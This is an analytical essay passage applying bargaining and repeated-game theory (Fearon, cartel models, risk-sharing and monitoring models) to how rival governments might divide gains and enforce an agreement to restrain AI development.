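Fearon assumes both states have the same temptation to cheat. In an AI race the temptations may differ, since the party with more chips and researchers may be able to do more with a few months of secret work. Suppose the strong party would get 3 by cheating, the weak party would still get 1.5, and δ is 0.7. To comply, the strong party needs at least 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.83, while the weak party needs only 0.10. The bargained share of 0.70, which held at this δ when the temptations were equal, is now too small for the strong party, and the weak party can get at most 0.17.

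Enforcement therefore favours whichever party, strong or weak, the bargained division leaves tempted to cheat. A government that seems able to profit from cheating can argue that it needs a larger share to stay honest, so it has a reason to preserve that ability, or at least to exaggerate it. But if the temptation is too large, no deal is possible. In the example, this happens once the strong party's temptation exceeds about 3.23, because the two minimum shares then add up to more than 1.

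### Punishment and the cost of having no deal

In these examples, the cost of racing sets the disagreement point, which affects what each party can bargain for, and it is also the punishment for cheating. The two effects largely offset each other. If the weak party's cost of racing rises by 0.1, its bargained share falls by 0.05, but at δ = 0.58 the share it needs in order to comply falls by 0.058, so its incentive to comply grows slightly.

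The punishment for cheating differs from the disagreement point if a cheater suffers something that a state without a deal does not. Suppose a party caught cheating faces an export ban as well as a race, and the ban lowers its payoff by another 0.1 a period. The ban doesn't change the disagreement point, so bargaining still produces a division of 0.70 and 0.30. At δ = 0.58, the ban lowers the weak party's minimum share to 0.282, and the bargained division now holds. If punishment is harsh enough, bargaining power alone determines the division.

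The ban has a different effect if the strong party imposes it on the weak party straight away and promises to lift it once the weak party signs, because it then also lowers the weak party's disagreement payoff. The strong party's share in the Nash solution rises to 0.75, but only shares up to about 0.718 are enforceable.

### Cartels with unequal members

Firms that fix prices illegally can't ask a court to enforce their agreement, so economists have studied this problem in cartels for decades. *Bargaining in Collusive Markets* (Andersson, 2006) models two firms with different discount factors that sell the same product at the monopoly price and divide the market. A firm that slightly undercuts the agreed price takes the whole market for one period. After that, prices fall to cost and neither firm makes a profit again. If the monopoly profit is 1 per period, a firm with discount factor δ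 and a share s of that profit gets s/(1 − δ) by staying in the cartel and 1 by undercutting, so it stays only if s is at least 1 − δ. This is Fearon's minimum share with a = 1 and no cost of racing.

Patience increases the share a firm can get by bargaining but reduces the share needed to stop it from undercutting. In Andersson's model, the firms take turns making offers, which favours the more patient one. Suppose the patient firm has a discount factor (δ) of 0.8 and makes the first offer, while its rival has a δ of 0.4. If enforcement were not needed, the patient firm would get about 88 per cent of the market. But the rival will undercut unless it has at least 60 per cent, so the patient firm gets only 40 per cent. The limit can bind even when both firms are very patient. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the less patient firm would get about 8 per cent by bargaining, but it will undercut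 unless it has at least 10 per cent.

Harrington's earlier model, in *Collusion among asymmetric firms* (1989), used the Nash solution instead. According to Andersson, this gives the firms equal shares whenever both discount factors are above 0.5, because the Nash solution ignores differences in how the firms discount a steady stream of profits. Andersson finds this surprising. For the pair with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.4, the Nash solution would give the patient firm 50 per cent if enforcement were no problem, and the other theory would give it 88 per cent. When the rival's minimum share limits the division, both theories give the patient firm 40 per cent. Which theory of bargaining is right therefore matters less when few divisions are enforceable.

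The parties' shares can change over time. In *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu 2024), the impatient firms start with the largest share of the market and gradually cede it to the patient ones. An AI agreement could similarly give a government facing an election most of its benefits early, but the government's later share would still have to be large enough to stop it from cheating then.

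Differences in cost between firms correspond more closely to differences in the cost of racing. A low-cost firm can still make money in a price war by charging just under its rival's cost, so a price war is a mild punishment for it. *The Determination of Price and Output Quotas in a Heterogeneous Cartel* (Harrington, 1991) applies the Nash bargaining solution to the outcomes that such firms can sustain. The agreed price is higher than the one the low-cost firm would charge as a monopolist, so the less efficient firm affects the price as well as the division of the gains. Two unequal AI powers might likewise agree on a pace of development that neither would have chosen alone.

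The low-cost firm's protection depends on the punishment. Miklós-Thal (2008), in *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry*, shows that the rival can threaten to hold the price down to the low-cost firm's own cost, leaving that firm no profit. With this punishment, a cartel that splits the market equally at the low-cost firm's preferred price holds at a δ of 0.5, as it would with identical firms. As Miklós-Thal acknowledges, the threat's weakness is that the rival has to set a price at which it would lose money if it attracted any customers. Threatening a leading AI power with something worse than a race would raise the same doubt about whether the threat would be carried out.

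These models show which divisions could hold, but real firms may not find them. In laboratory experiments reviewed in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), collusion without explicit agreement fails when the firms are unequal. Talking doesn't remove the problem. Andersson quotes a survey of cartels by Levenstein and Suslow in which bargaining problems ended about a quarter of the episodes and did far more damage than secret cheating. Enforcement problems may have caused some of these bargaining problems, if a member's share had become too small to make compliance worthwhile, but the survey's figure doesn't separate out those cases.

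### Sharing risk without contracts

People in poor villages often help each other through bad harvests without a written contract. Someone with a good harvest gives up part of it and expects the same help later. They may be tempted to keep it all, but the others would punish that by leaving them to face future bad years alone.

Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, proves that however patient two such people are, some divisions that both prefer to going alone will not hold. Suppose the entire harvest goes to one of them each year, with equal chances for each, and each person's satisfaction is the square root of what they consume. Going alone is then as good as a steady quarter of the harvest. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady share must be at least 30 per cent to stop whoever has the harvest from keeping it and going alone. A steady 28 per cent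 is therefore better than going alone but unenforceable. With a discount factor of 0.5, even an equal split is unenforceable.

Kocherlakota notes that if only one party cannot make binding promises, any steady division works as long as that party's share is large enough. The other party no longer needs a minimum share to keep the agreement. In the worked example at δ = 0.58, a weak party that became able to make binding promises, perhaps through controls built into its chips, would get 0.30 instead of 0.34. It might still want to make binding promises at a lower δ, where the alternative is no agreement.

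Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, work out how an efficient arrangement between households should respond when circumstances change. Each set of circumstances has its own range of enforceable divisions. If last year's division is still within the range, the households keep it. If not, they move it just far enough to be within the range, which leaves one household indifferent between staying and leaving. The new division then carries over to the following year.

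In the worked example, suppose δ drops from 0.9 to 0.58 because one side moves its research into facilities that are harder to watch. Under this rule, the strong party's share would fall from 0.70 to 0.66, the smallest change that keeps the weak party in the agreement. If inspectors later restore δ to 0.9, the share stays at 0.66. The weak party thus earns a lasting improvement by complying while δ is low, and expecting that improvement helps keep it compliant during that period. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) finds that these adjustments eventually stop and risk is fully shared if people are sufficiently patient, but that the adjustments never stop if people are less patient.

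Ligon and colleagues tested the rule against consumption records from three Indian villages. It fit the records better than either the assumption that villagers share all risk or a version in which the division returns to its starting point whenever it can. It could fully explain how a household's consumption responded to changes in its income. However, it did not predict the distribution of consumption between rich and poor well, since wealthier households consumed less than predicted. The evidence therefore supports the idea that the need for enforcement changes shares over time. It gives much less support to the rule's predictions of how large unequal parties' shares will be, which negotiators would most like to know.

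### Agreements that can be reopened

Constrained Nash bargaining assumes that the parties negotiate once and then decide only whether to comply. If they can renegotiate after a violation, the Nash solution gives the violator the same share as before, because the disagreement point is still the same race.

*A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013) builds this possibility into the game by letting the parties bargain in every period. What happens when they fail to agree can depend on what they did in the past, but not on who made the last offer or what it contained. In *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2023), the parties' most recent agreement determines what happens if they fail to reach a new one. For instance, a treaty could specify that during talks after a violation, the cheater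 stays paused while the victim may advance. The cheater would then have to make concessions to end this arrangement.

This resembles penance, but the parties may never have to carry it out. An early draft of Miller and Watson's *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the fallback has one party cheating while the other complies. Both would be better off cooperating, so they agree to cooperate immediately and one pays the other. That payment, set relative to the fallback, is the punishment. Ligon and colleagues make a related point about villages, where households can move a cheater to the worst arrangement it would still accept instead of ending the scheme.

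In these models, bargaining power affects how much cooperation the parties can sustain as well as how they split the gains. A party that bargains well recovers part of any punishment in the talks that follow, so the threat of punishment deters it less. In the 2023 article's main example, a worker with less bargaining power makes less effort, because the worker expects the stronger employer to bargain down the bonuses that reward it. Miller and Watson find that even very patient parties may fail to achieve all the possible gains, depending on the game and the bargaining procedure. If the same holds for AI, the stronger power's skill in renegotiation could reduce how much restraint the two can sustain, which would hurt the stronger power too.

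### Whether the gains can be divided at all

All of these calculations assume that the parties can transfer gains to each other without loss, so if the weak party needs another 0.04, the strong party can hand it over. Money comes closest to making this possible. Cartel members have paid one another despite the legal risk. Miklós-Thal cites the makers of lysine, an animal-feed additive, who compensated one another when a firm sold more than its allotment. With such payments, differences in the firms' costs generally make a cartel easier to sustain, because the most efficient firm can produce more and pay the others to stay idle.

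Only gains that stop when a party cheats help to keep it honest. These include all of a yearly payment but none of a payment on signature, which the recipient keeps whatever it does next. The parties can therefore use a payment on signature to restore the bargained division without tempting either side to cheat. At δ = 0.58, the weak party could take 0.34 of the gains in every later period and pay the strong party, on signature, about a tenth of the gains that both sides together receive in one detection lag. Its overall return would then be equivalent to a steady 0.30. Where the strong party needs 0.83, it could pay the weak party roughly four-tenths of the joint gains from one detection lag on signature.

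If parties can pay in advance, enforcement limits their later shares but not the overall division, as long as some division is enforceable. How much the limits in this section matter therefore depends on whether governments would make such payments. A legislature might well refuse to send a large sum to a rival in exchange for future restraint. Ligon and colleagues describe a further complication in villages, where savings would let a household post a bond but would also make it easier for the household to manage alone.

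Governments are more likely to bargain over inspections. Fearon recounts that in six years of talks on banning all nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed mainly over the number of on-site inspections and how to conduct them. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev doubted that inspectors would refrain from spying: "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." The number of inspections is easy to adjust, but relaxing inspections also makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose the strong party gives the weak party its missing 0.04 by relaxing inspections, and the longer delay in detecting cheating lowers the weak party's δ from 0.58 to 0.55. The weak party now has 0.34 but needs 0.40, so the agreement is less stable than it would be with a cash payment of the same value.

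Compute caps, which limit the computing power each side may use, have a similar drawback. They can be divided as finely as the missile limits the superpowers negotiated in the SALT I talks, where Fearon finds that the hardest questions were which missiles to count and what relative levels to allow. But a party with a higher cap is also better equipped for a breakout. At δ = 0.7, each extra 0.1 of temptation raises the share a party needs by 0.03, so a higher cap helps only if every 0.1 it adds to a party's share adds less than about 0.33 to its temptation. A higher cap on chips suited to running existing models but poorly suited to training new ones would be more likely to meet that condition.

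Access to advanced models can be worth a great deal to the recipient and cost the provider little, so it may increase the total gains rather than just redistribute them. If the provider runs the model on its own computers, it can cut off a recipient that cheats, so continuing access works like a yearly payment. If it instead hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, the recipient keeps them after cheating and may also race more effectively.

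Some gains lose much of their value when the parties split them. Urpelainen calls this increasing returns and gives the example of an island too small to make two viable territories. In his illustration, each party to an equal split gets a quarter of the value of the whole, so half the value is lost. Being first to a powerful AI system may be similar, since half a lead may be worth much less than half the value of a full one. If payoffs in the worked example equal the square of each party's share, the lowest δ at which any division holds rises from about 0.556 to 0.68. At δ = 0.58, the strong party would need a share of 76 per cent and the weak party 58 per cent, so no division would hold.

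Urpelainen suggests that states can avoid this waste by linking the issue to others, so that each side wins outright on something, or by letting an arbitrator or a lottery award the whole prize. A lottery is fair before the draw, but the loser must then keep to an agreement that gives it nothing. In the worked example, the weak party would keep to it after losing if δ were at least 0.75, but the strong party would do so only if δ were at least about 0.94, because it has less to fear from a race.

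## Why a longer future can delay agreement

Fearon concluded that a long shadow of the future can make agreements harder to reach, even though it makes them easier to keep. In the last section's worked example, patience and quick detection widened the range of enforceable divisions, so two patient governments have more possible deals to argue about. They also care more about which deal they get, because they give more weight to the later years, when its terms will still apply.

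### Holding out for the better deal

Fearon models the talks as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side suffers losses while waiting for the other to give up. Only two deals are available, and both are enforceable. The first state gets a share x under the deal it prefers and a smaller share y under the other. Until one state concedes, both race and bear yearly losses from having no deal, c1 and c2. If x = 0.7, y = 0.5, c1 = 0.1 and c2 = 0.5, the first state is the strong party and holds out for the 70:30 split that bargaining power alone would produce, while the weak party holds out for an equal split.

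By conceding, the strong party would get 0.5 a year instead of −0.1, so each year of holding out costs it 0.6. Winning would bring it an extra 0.2 a year for ever, which at a discount rate (r) of 10 per cent is worth 0.2/0.1 = 2 today. It is therefore willing to go on waiting only if the weak party concedes at a rate of at least 30 per cent a year, since 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The weak party loses 0.8 for each year it waits, so it needs the strong party to concede at a rate of 40 per cent. In equilibrium, each side concedes at exactly the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. The combined rate is 70 per cent a year, and the average wait is 1/0.7, or about 1.4 years. In general, if the parties do not settle at once, the expected delay is

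(x − y)/(r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)]).

At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the delay is about 7 years. The extra 0.2 a year is now worth 10 instead of 2, while each side loses the same amount as before from a year of waiting. Each side is therefore willing to wait for a much smaller chance of winning, so in equilibrium each concedes at a fifth of the earlier rate. The lower discount rate also makes both deals easier to enforce. If cheating yields 1.5 a year, as in the earlier example, both remain enforceable with a detection lag of up to 4.7 years at a discount rate of 10 per cent, and up to 23.5 years at 2 per cent.

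The longer wait leaves the parties no worse off by their own reckoning. Since each is indifferent between waiting and conceding now, neither can expect more than the value of its worse deal. At either discount rate, the two waste a fifth of the possible gains, which equals the amount in dispute. But if racing also endangers people who have no part in the talks, the longer wait exposes them to that danger for five times as long.

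In this equilibrium, the strong party concedes first in four cases out of seven, because the weak party suffers more from waiting and needs better odds to keep going. This implausible result disappears in Fearon's second version of the model, where each state knows its own cost of having no deal but not its rival's. The winner takes all the gains, and each cost c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2. A state holds out for (1/r) ln[c/(2(c − 1))], where r is the discount rate, to prove that the lack of a deal hurts it relatively little. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a state with a cost of 2 concedes immediately, one with 1.5 waits about four years and one with 1.1 waits about 17.

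Fearon gives the average delay in this version as (ln 8 − 1)/r, or roughly 1/r. That is the average time at which the more stubborn side would have given up, but agreement comes when the less stubborn side gives up. Under the same strategies, this takes (1 − ln 2)/r on average, or about 3 years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and 15 years at 2 per cent. This delay is shorter than Fearon's figure but is still inversely proportional to the discount rate.

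### Which disputes reach the table

Holding out for a deal is pointless if the deal will collapse. In the example, the 70:30 split is enforceable only if δ, measured over one detection lag, is at least 0.60, and the equal split only if δ is at least 0.625. Below 0.60, the parties have no reason to bargain seriously over either split. Between 0.60 and 0.625, the weak party gains nothing by demanding an equal split, so it should accept 70:30 at once. Damaging standoffs begin above 0.625, where cooperation looks easiest, because both splits are then enforceable and the weak party can gain by holding out for the equal one.

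This selection effect complicates the evidence, because scholars who study negotiations mostly see cases in which both sides already expected a deal to hold. They therefore find disputes over terms and little fear of cheating. Fearon cites a study of the 1978 Bonn economic summit by Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, who found little sign that such fear had hampered the talks. His model predicts findings like theirs even if enforcement problems have prevented many other negotiations from starting. Where leaders do expect cheating, he predicts discussions about monitoring, vague commitments made for political purposes, or no talks at all. The planned dialogue on superintelligence between Washington and Beijing could turn out to be either of the first two. *The Shadow of the Future and International Bargaining* (Bearce, Floros and McKibben, 2009) treats whether bargaining occurs at all as a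 separate question, using a framework with three phases instead of Fearon's two.

Fearon's main case is the early Cold War, when the superpowers kept arming. If they were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a long shadow of the future, they should have worked out how to verify arms limits and then adopted them. Monitoring was part of the problem, because the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections. The two sides bargained seriously only when each could check the other from outside, first over the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests and then, with reconnaissance satellites, over the missile limits of SALT I.

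But Fearon doubts that monitoring was the main obstacle in the 1950s. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, backed the "Open Skies" plan for mutual aerial inspection in 1955 largely to deflect public pressure for arms control. In a memo that June, he argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished".

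The memo is good evidence that a senior official saw the arms race as something to outlast. It is weaker evidence that he was patient, because Dulles expected the Soviet Union to tire first and might have held out for that reason even if he discounted the future fairly heavily. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista interprets the same period as a game of Deadlock, in which most American officials preferred an unrestrained race to any agreement they thought they could get.

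Fearon also compares different kinds of agreement. He acknowledges that discount rates are hard to measure, so he uses the expected life of an agreement as a rough substitute. Border disputes and civil wars, whose settlements are meant to last, often go on for years, while governments quickly agree on short-lived interventions in currency markets. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired. These cases fit the model, but a border usually matters more than a currency intervention for other reasons too, which could also explain the longer disputes.

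Quantitative studies provide limited evidence on how a longer future affects delay. In *Rewarding Impatience*, Blaydes (2004) used a simple version of Fearon's model to argue that impatience can be a source of bargaining strength, much as it was for the impatient firm in Andersson's cartel, and applied it to the oil producers' cartel OPEC. Goodrich (2006), in *A Comment on 'Rewarding Impatience'*, found computer-related errors in the statistics and re-estimated the results, and Blaydes (2006) responded in *'Rewarding Impatience' Revisited*. Their exchange was about who gets more, so it provides little evidence about how long agreement takes. A laboratory experiment in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2014) is more relevant because its subjects became more likely to choose destructive conflict over settlement as the future became more important. However, they were deciding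 whether to settle, while the states in Fearon's model are deciding which settlement to hold out for.

### Offers and counter-offers

Fearon limits the states in his model to two possible deals, partly because a government may have to win over its own ministries before it can make a new offer. But two powers negotiating compute caps could compromise on any level between their opening demands.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models two sides that take turns proposing any division. Suppose both discount a payoff by the same factor δ for each round of delay, and whoever proposes expects a share b of the total. The other side can reject the offer and make the next proposal itself, which is worth δb today, so it accepts any offer at least that good. The proposer offers exactly that much, so 1 − b = δb and b = 1/(1 + δ). When offers follow each other quickly, δ is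 close to 1 and each side gets about half.

In the worked example, the two sides split the joint gain over a race equally, so the strong party gets 0.70, as in the Nash solution. It gets this share immediately, whatever the discount rate, because both sides can work out where the bargaining would end. The split depends on how delay reduces each side's payoff. If each side instead loses a fixed amount every round, Rubinstein finds that the side that loses less per round gets everything.

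Such models predict immediate agreement, but real talks often drag on. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) criticizes models with a fixed last round for this, citing experiments in which bargainers looked only a little way ahead. It explains delay by assuming that negotiators lose track of how far the talks have gone.

Private information can also produce delay, but theorists disagree about how patience affects it. Fearon reports that under fairly restrictive conditions, agreement becomes immediate as the loss from waiting shrinks, which is the opposite of his own result. In other equilibria, the delay grows without limit. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul found that standoffs reappear under almost any bargaining procedure if each side is unsure of the other's strategy and offers come quickly enough. Even Fearon's two-deal game has equilibria in which one side concedes at the start, so he claims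 only that a long future will produce damaging standoffs in some cases.

Rival AI powers would have to decide whether to keep racing during talks, but Rubinstein's bargainers do nothing to each other between offers. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) adds a similar choice by having the two sides play a prisoner's dilemma once after each rejected offer. An accepted offer is binding, so the model leaves out the enforcement problem.

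If both sides race after every rejection, they agree at once on Rubinstein's shares. But if T, C, R and S are 0.6, 0.4, 0 and −0.2, there is another equilibrium in which the first side holds back alone whenever the second rejects an offer, and the second compensates it in the next proposal. This makes rejection more attractive to the second side, so if both are patient, the first side's share when it proposes drops from about 0.5 to about 0.3. Having such different equilibria also makes delay possible, because the prospect of worse terms can deter each side from settling early. If T is 0.9 and S is −1.1, a side that holds back alone loses more than the other could gain, and immediate agreement is the only equilibrium.

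In Busch and Wen's model, agreement can be delayed only if the parties are patient, but making them more patient does not lengthen the delay. Gan's payoffs resemble those in Busch and Wen's first example, because a government that holds back alone loses 0.4 compared with a race, while its rival gains 2.2. Which government holds back during the talks could therefore affect the final terms as much as the offers do.

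### When waiting means racing

Models of AI races often leave out the time it takes to agree. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model choose only once between a race and a moratorium, and that a sequence of moves might change whether a moratorium is rational.

In Fearon's formula, higher racing costs shorten the standoff. If both parties' costs in the example rise by 1, the average delay at a discount rate of 10 per cent falls from 1.4 years to about seven months. Patient parties respond even more to the danger of losing the deal. Suppose each year of racing carries a 5 per cent chance of permanently ruling out agreement and leaving both sides with their race payoffs. This reduces the parties' willingness to wait as much as adding 5 percentage points to the discount rate would. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the average time to a concession falls from 7 years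 to about 2, but there is still roughly a 9 per cent chance that agreement becomes impossible before either party concedes.

This helps only if the danger is already present and both sides recognise it. *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats*, which models strikes, finds that disputes last longer when their costs rise in the long run, and that the long-run threat largely determines the wage the parties settle on. An AI race that seems fairly safe today but ruinous in five years has the same pattern of costs. Warnings about the later danger might therefore do more to change the terms of a deal than to speed it up.

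Rivals may also hold out over who stops first, even if they have no treaty to argue about. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, when firms learn of each other's stops only after a delay, each wants to stop second and waits for confirmation that the other has stopped. If they find out quickly enough, both eventually stop. Under certain conditions on profits, they overshoot the limit that applies when stops are visible at once by an average amount that is at most proportional to the average delay.

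A party that expects to pull ahead has another reason to wait. Suppose the strong party expects to gain 0.1 a year from racing, starting next year, instead of losing 0.1. The Nash solution would then give it 0.80 a year instead of 0.70. If it races for another year, it will be 0.8 worse off that year than if it settled now. But at a discount rate of 10 per cent, the extra 0.1 a year is worth about 0.9 today, so it waits. It would settle now only if its discount rate were above about 12 per cent.

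The weak party could avoid this delay by offering slightly more than 0.71 immediately, which would leave it better off than a year of racing followed by a share of 0.20. It will not make this offer if it doubts the forecast or expects to catch up. If each side believes its next generation of models will improve its position, both will wait. Even if they settle, a later shift in power may lead one of them to reopen the terms. Waiting also risks losing the deal altogether, because in Gan's model computing power eventually grows to the point where monitoring cannot support any agreement.

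A short agreement would give the parties less to fight over. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a limited time. In the example, a one-year pause puts only 0.2 at stake, while the strong party loses 0.6 and the weak party 0.8 by holding out for a year. Two governments might therefore agree on terms for one year more easily than on permanent ones. But if they don't expect to renew the pause, each has a reason to cheat before it ends. And the more firmly they expect to renew it on the same terms, the more those terms are worth fighting over.

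## How the difficulty of detecting cheating changes the deal

The calculations so far mostly assume that a party always notices cheating after a fixed lag. In practice, inspectors might find a hidden data centre in the first month, in the tenth year or never. That uncertainty affects which divisions of the gains will hold and can change which party can demand more.

### A chance of detection works like impatience

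Suppose a cheater gets a in every period until its rival finds out, and the rival finds out with probability p at the end of each period. A permanent race then follows, worth −c a period. If V is the total value of cheating, then

V = a + δ[(1 − p)V − pc/(1 − δ)].

The cheater gets a now. In the next period it is either still undiscovered, and so back where it started, or racing for good. Solving for V and multiplying by 1 − δ gives the average value of cheating per period:

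(1 − δ′)a − δ′c, where δ′ = δp/(1 − δ + δp).

A party complies only if its share of the gains is at least this large. The expression is the minimum share from Fearon's model with δ′ in place of δ, so a low chance of detection has the same effect as impatience. If detection is certain, δ′ equals δ. For a party with δ = 0.9, δ′ is 0.82 when p is 50 per cent, 0.64 when p is 20 per cent and 0.47 when p is 10 per cent.

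In the worked division, the bargained split of 0.70 for the strong party and 0.30 for the weak one held only if δ was at least 0.60. With δ = 0.9 and imperfect detection, it holds only if p is at least about 17 per cent. Between about 14 and 17 per cent, a deal is still possible, but the weak party needs more than 0.30 to stay honest. Below about 14 per cent, no division holds. A drop of about three percentage points in p can therefore turn a deal on the bargained terms into no deal, and no inspectorate could estimate p that precisely.

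These requirements look lenient. If a period is a year, a party that faces a 17 per cent chance of detection each year can expect to cheat for about six years before anyone notices. With Gan's payoffs from earlier sections, a yearly chance of about 5 per cent would be enough. The requirements are this low because the formula treats a late discovery as just as useful as an early one, since the same race follows. In AI, a rival that learns of a breakout after six years may already have lost the race.

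### Whether secrecy is bargaining power

One party may be easier to watch than the other. If the strong party is an open society where cheating has a 90 per cent chance of being detected each period, and the weak party is a closed one where the chance is 10 per cent, the strong party's δ′ is 0.89 and the weak party's is 0.47. The weak party then needs at least 0.55 of the gains, while the strong party needs only 0.08. A deal is still possible, and constrained Nash bargaining gives the weak party 0.55, nearly twice what it would get if it were open too.

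The strong party could also try to be the closed one. Each cell of this table gives the strong party's payoff first and the weak party's second. The chance of detecting cheating is 90 per cent for an open party and 10 per cent for a closed one.

| | Weak party open | Weak party closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong party open** | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| **Strong party closed** | 0.74, 0.26 | no deal: −0.10, −0.50 |

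Each party wants to be the only closed one, but if both are closed, they end up in the race. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Secrecy helps the strong party less because its bargained share is already close to the 0.74 it would need.

Opacity need not give the weak party bargaining power. The strong party can answer the demand for 0.55 by proposing that the weak party admit enough inspectors to raise its chance of being caught to 17 per cent and then accept 0.30. If openness does not harm the weak party and is itself negotiable, the Nash solution favours this proposal. With inspections, each party gains 0.8 over the race, for a product of 0.64, whereas the deal without them gives gains of 0.55 and 1.05, for a product of about 0.58.

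Secrecy improves the weak party's terms only if that party cannot open itself to inspection, or would lose too much by doing so. Suppose inspections good enough to enforce the deal would also expose secrets worth k a period to the weak party. If k is below about 0.08, the Nash solution still includes inspections, with some compensation for the party that admits them. If k is higher, the solution omits inspections and gives the weak party 0.55. A government that wants the larger share therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much inspections would hurt it.

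The advantage also disappears if the weak party is too secretive. Once its chance of being caught falls below about 4.5 per cent, it would need so large a share that the strong party would be tempted to cheat, and no deal is possible. The strong party also doesn't know how likely it is to catch a closed rival. It faces a state that demands better terms, says it would cheat without them, and refuses inspections that would remove the temptation. A legislature would probably reject such terms, so in practice secrecy is more likely to end the talks than to win concessions.

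### How much monitoring both sides will buy

Gan's model drops the assumption that a late discovery is as good as an early one. A finding is useful only if it comes within the response window, w months from the start of the breakout. Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of at least one in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A government that is caught in time gets the race payoff R, and one that isn't gets the breakout payoff T. Compliance pays when

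C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))R + e^(−mw)T,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with the gain from cooperating. In Gan's example it is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. A 12-month window therefore requires about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate the average wait for a finding is 31 months, and the chance of one within the window is about 32 per cent.

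Each government must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. If each unit of m costs a government η, that government will pay for at most (C − R)/η, because beyond that point it would prefer the race. An agreement is possible only if the rate needed to deter the more tempted government is no higher than the rate the less willing government will pay for. Gan sets η at 27, so each government, which gains 1.5 by cooperating rather than racing, will accept up to 0.056 findings a month. Deterrence with a 12-month window costs 0.86 and leaves each government with 1.64, well above the 1.0 it would get from racing.

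At this monitoring cost, the shortest window that can support an agreement is 6.9 months. Halving the cost reduces that to 3.4 months, while doubling it raises it to 13.8, so a 12-month window would be too short. The figure of 27 is illustrative, so these results show only how strongly the outcome depends on the cost of monitoring. The window must also cover the time a government needs to restart its own programme, so quick detection is of little use to a government that cannot act on it.

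The condition is harder to meet when the parties are unequal. If the weaker one would win only 45 per cent of the control in a race, it gains less from cooperation and more from a breakout, and the shortest workable window rises from 6.9 to 8.9 months. Both governments pay for the same monitoring in Gan's model, so the one that gains less from cooperating limits how much monitoring both can have. The stronger government could relax that limit by offering to pay part of its rival's bill, but the model doesn't include this possibility.

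### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

At the 32 per cent threshold, a government expects to gain no more from cheating than from complying, but if it cheats anyway, it succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Monitoring can therefore deter a breakout even if it would probably fail to stop one.

Prevention costs far more. Keeping the chance of a successful breakout at or below β requires m ≥ ln(1/β)/w. For a 10 per cent chance and a 12-month window, that is 0.19 findings a month at a cost of 5.2, more than three times what either government gains from the agreement. Even the most intensive monitoring that both would pay for, 0.056 findings a month, would leave a breakout with a 51 per cent chance of success. The two governments could afford to hold that chance to 10 per cent only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

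Whether deterrence is enough depends on how well each government knows the other's payoffs. Governments that value control more highly are deterred only by a higher chance of detection, with the same thresholds as those found earlier for δ, so monitoring designed for a milder government will not deter them. Meeting the highest threshold, a 70 per cent chance of detection, would cost 2.7, while the governments in the example gain only 1.5 from the deal. Negotiators who trust their estimate of the rival's motives can rely on deterrence, but those who fear a reckless successor, or a ministry acting without its leaders' knowledge, will want something closer to prevention, which may cost more than the deal is worth.

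### False alarms

In Gan's model, every finding of cheating is correct. Real monitoring also casts suspicion on parties that haven't cheated, for example when there is an unexplained load on the power grid or when a clerical error makes a crate of chips appear to be missing. The grim trigger is poorly suited to such evidence, because a single mistake ends the agreement for ever.

The classic analysis of this problem, Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), studies a cartel whose firms agree to limit output but cannot observe one another's production. Each firm sees only the market price, which may fall because a member has secretly produced more or because customers are buying less. When the price drops low enough, all the firms start a price war and later return to the agreement. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, which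 tests this prediction in the laboratory, notes that the price war continues for its full length regardless of changes in demand.

In this theory, price wars happen even though nobody cheats. Every firm can work out that its rivals had no reason to cheat, so the low price must have come from weak demand. They fight anyway, because if they excused low prices, each firm would have a reason to cheat. Keeping everyone honest therefore requires some punishment of the innocent, and it is better to keep each price war short.

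Gan's payoffs can illustrate the loss. Suppose δ = 0.9 and inspectors wrongly report cheating in 5 per cent of years in which both governments comply. After any report, true or false, both race for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. The last column gives the lowest chance of a report, in a year when a government cheats, that would deter cheating.

| Length of the race after a report | Average yearly payoff from the agreement | Detection needed to deter cheating |
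|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.44 | 59% |
| Three years | 2.34 | 26% |
| Five years | 2.27 | 20% |
| For ever | 2.03 | 13% |

Without false alarms the agreement would be worth 2.50 a year. If the punishment for suspected cheating is a permanent race, false alarms destroy almost a third of what the governments gain over racing. If it is a one-year race, they destroy about 4 per cent. But the short race deters cheating only if inspectors catch most of it, so parties with poor inspectors have to threaten long races, which a false alarm may start.

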